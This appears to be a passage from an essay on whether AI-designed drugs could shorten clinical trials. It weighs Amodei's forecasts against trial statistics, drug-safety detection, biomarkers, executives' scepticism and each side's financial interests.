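Amodei suggested in an interview that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo replied in Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that a drug's chance of success is different from the time needed to demonstrate that success.

Her example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss very similar to that in women after the menopause, and drugs that help these rats usually help women too. About 84 per cent of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases. Yet even when researchers are confident in a drug, they have to wait for enough bones to break, so the trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people and last three to five years. Suppose 3 per cent of untreated women have a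 fracture during a trial and the drug halves that risk. With 5,000 women in each group, researchers would expect 150 fractures against 75, a difference of about five standard deviations. With 500 in each group, the expected difference is only 1.6 standard deviations, which chance could easily hide.

Even an unusually good animal model leaves success far from certain, since about one late-stage osteoporosis trial in six still fails. Teslo accepts that large trials might become a formality if AI could make success almost certain, but she does not expect AI to get close to that without much more data from people. She therefore wants more small, early trials, in which researchers can learn how a drug behaves in the body and quickly try again.

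One reader of Asimov Press objected that she was imagining ordinary drugs. If every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a drug, the reader argued, nobody would need 15 years of studies to show that it was safe and effective. In his essay, Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that large effects show up quickly.

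A small trial can establish a large benefit. If one patient in ten would recover without treatment, the probability that all of the first 20 patients would recover on a drug that does nothing is 10^-20. But 20 patients are too few to establish that the drug is safe. If none of them suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14 per cent. Trials with tens of thousands of people clearly established that the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which Amodei uses as an example of fast approval, worked. But the trials did not reveal that the vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, which affected something like one in ten thousand young men. Doctors found this only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

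A reliable early sign of benefit or harm, called a biomarker, could shorten the wait. An AI might find one, but Transformer notes a circularity. To show that a biomarker predicts which patients will live longer, researchers need patients who have already been followed long enough to find out. They could then use the biomarker in later trials of similar drugs.

### Interests on both sides

Drug company executives are much less optimistic than Amodei. Jeff Leiden of Vertex told the Wall Street Journal that a technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90 per cent of disease in seven years was "complete BS", as Mint reports. Pascal Soriot, who runs AstraZeneca, called talk of AI curing cancer "a little bit of a jump". George Yancopoulos of Regeneron doubts that AI will cut drug development from 15 years to five.

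Much of their evidence concerns AI that analyses existing data. That AI firms failed to find a working drug in Vertex's data, for example, is weak evidence about a future system that could run its own experiments. Bayer's experience even partly supports the optimists. Its gene therapy unit used AI to search 100 million patient records in a few days for the five diseases best suited to its editing technology. Those records already contained useful information that people could not have extracted by hand in that time.

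Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic was courting investors when it released its video, and it sells AI to drug companies. But it is also buying biotechnology companies, and SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* reports that it is building laboratories, which suggests it doesn't expect thinking alone to be enough. Amodei wrote in August that most people think claims about AI curing cancer are deceptive, and that an actual cure would persuade them.

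The executives have reason to tell investors that AI cannot replace their companies' expertise, though their companies are also buying AI. AstraZeneca recently agreed to pay the AI company Insitro $40 million up front to help find new drugs. Some of the experts in Transformer's article run companies that do laboratory experiments, and one invests in companies that create new biological data, so they gain if people believe that data are the bottleneck. Yudkowsky and Soares have no AI to sell, but their warning is more persuasive if superhuman AI would not have to wait long for experiments. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but they are a good reason to rely more on the arguments than on the forecasts.

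### What better experiments would leave uncertain

Better instruments and well-chosen experiments would remove a lot of uncertainty about how bodies work. They could show what the unexplained genes of the simplest cell do, which proteins cause a disease, and which human tissues respond to an antibody like TGN1412. They could also give doctors far more information about a patient's current state.

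Some of the information a doctor needs appears only after treatment begins. Reis-Filho and Chang describe a study of small-cell lung cancer that measured fragments of tumour DNA in patients' blood. The amount before treatment did not distinguish patients who would respond to platinum chemotherapy from those who would not. After one cycle, it had fallen by more than half in every patient who responded. A doctor could use this result to stop a treatment that is not working, though some patients with such a fall may still not respond. But no one could have used it to choose the treatment. A better instrument might have found some difference between the patients beforehand, or part of the difference might not have existed yet.

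Knowing which theory is right doesn't make the outcome certain either. With two possible theories, the probability of an outcome is

P(outcome) = P(A) · P(outcome | A) + P(B) · P(outcome | B)

Suppose a drug has a 90 per cent chance of helping a patient if theory A is true and a 10 per cent chance if theory B is true. If the two theories are equally likely, the forecast is 50 per cent. Experiments that establish A raise it to 90 per cent, and further confirmation of A doesn't change it. If the remaining 10 per cent chance of failure comes from measurable differences between patients, a new test could sort them into those the drug will help and those it won't, but no test can do this if the failures come from molecular noise that has not happened yet. Instruments also cannot detect an infection that the patient will catch in eight years, and in chaotic tissue they extend the forecast only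 slightly further ahead.

None of the main participants in this dispute claims that greater intelligence would make an outcome certain. Amodei writes in his essay that nobody can know the future with any certainty. He forecasts that cancer cases and deaths will fall by 95 per cent or more, but expects some rare cancers to persist. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could sometimes skip the tests by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Doctors already do this when they don't yet know which bacterium is causing an infection and give an antibiotic that kills several kinds. This approach doesn't require a certain prediction, but it works only when a single treatment can cover all the possibilities.

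An intervention can cure or eradicate a disease even if its outcome for each person is uncertain. Amodei lost his father to hepatitis C a few years before new drugs made it curable, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. Those drugs cure around 95 per cent of patients, so each new patient still has about a one in twenty chance of not being cured. Vaccination eradicated smallpox although the vaccine did not protect everyone and killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients.

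The essay's boldest medical forecast is that AI could help double the human lifespan to about 150 years. A footnote adds that people might achieve this within five to ten years without knowing it yet. A 50-year-old who took a life-extending drug in 2036 would not turn 150 until 2136.
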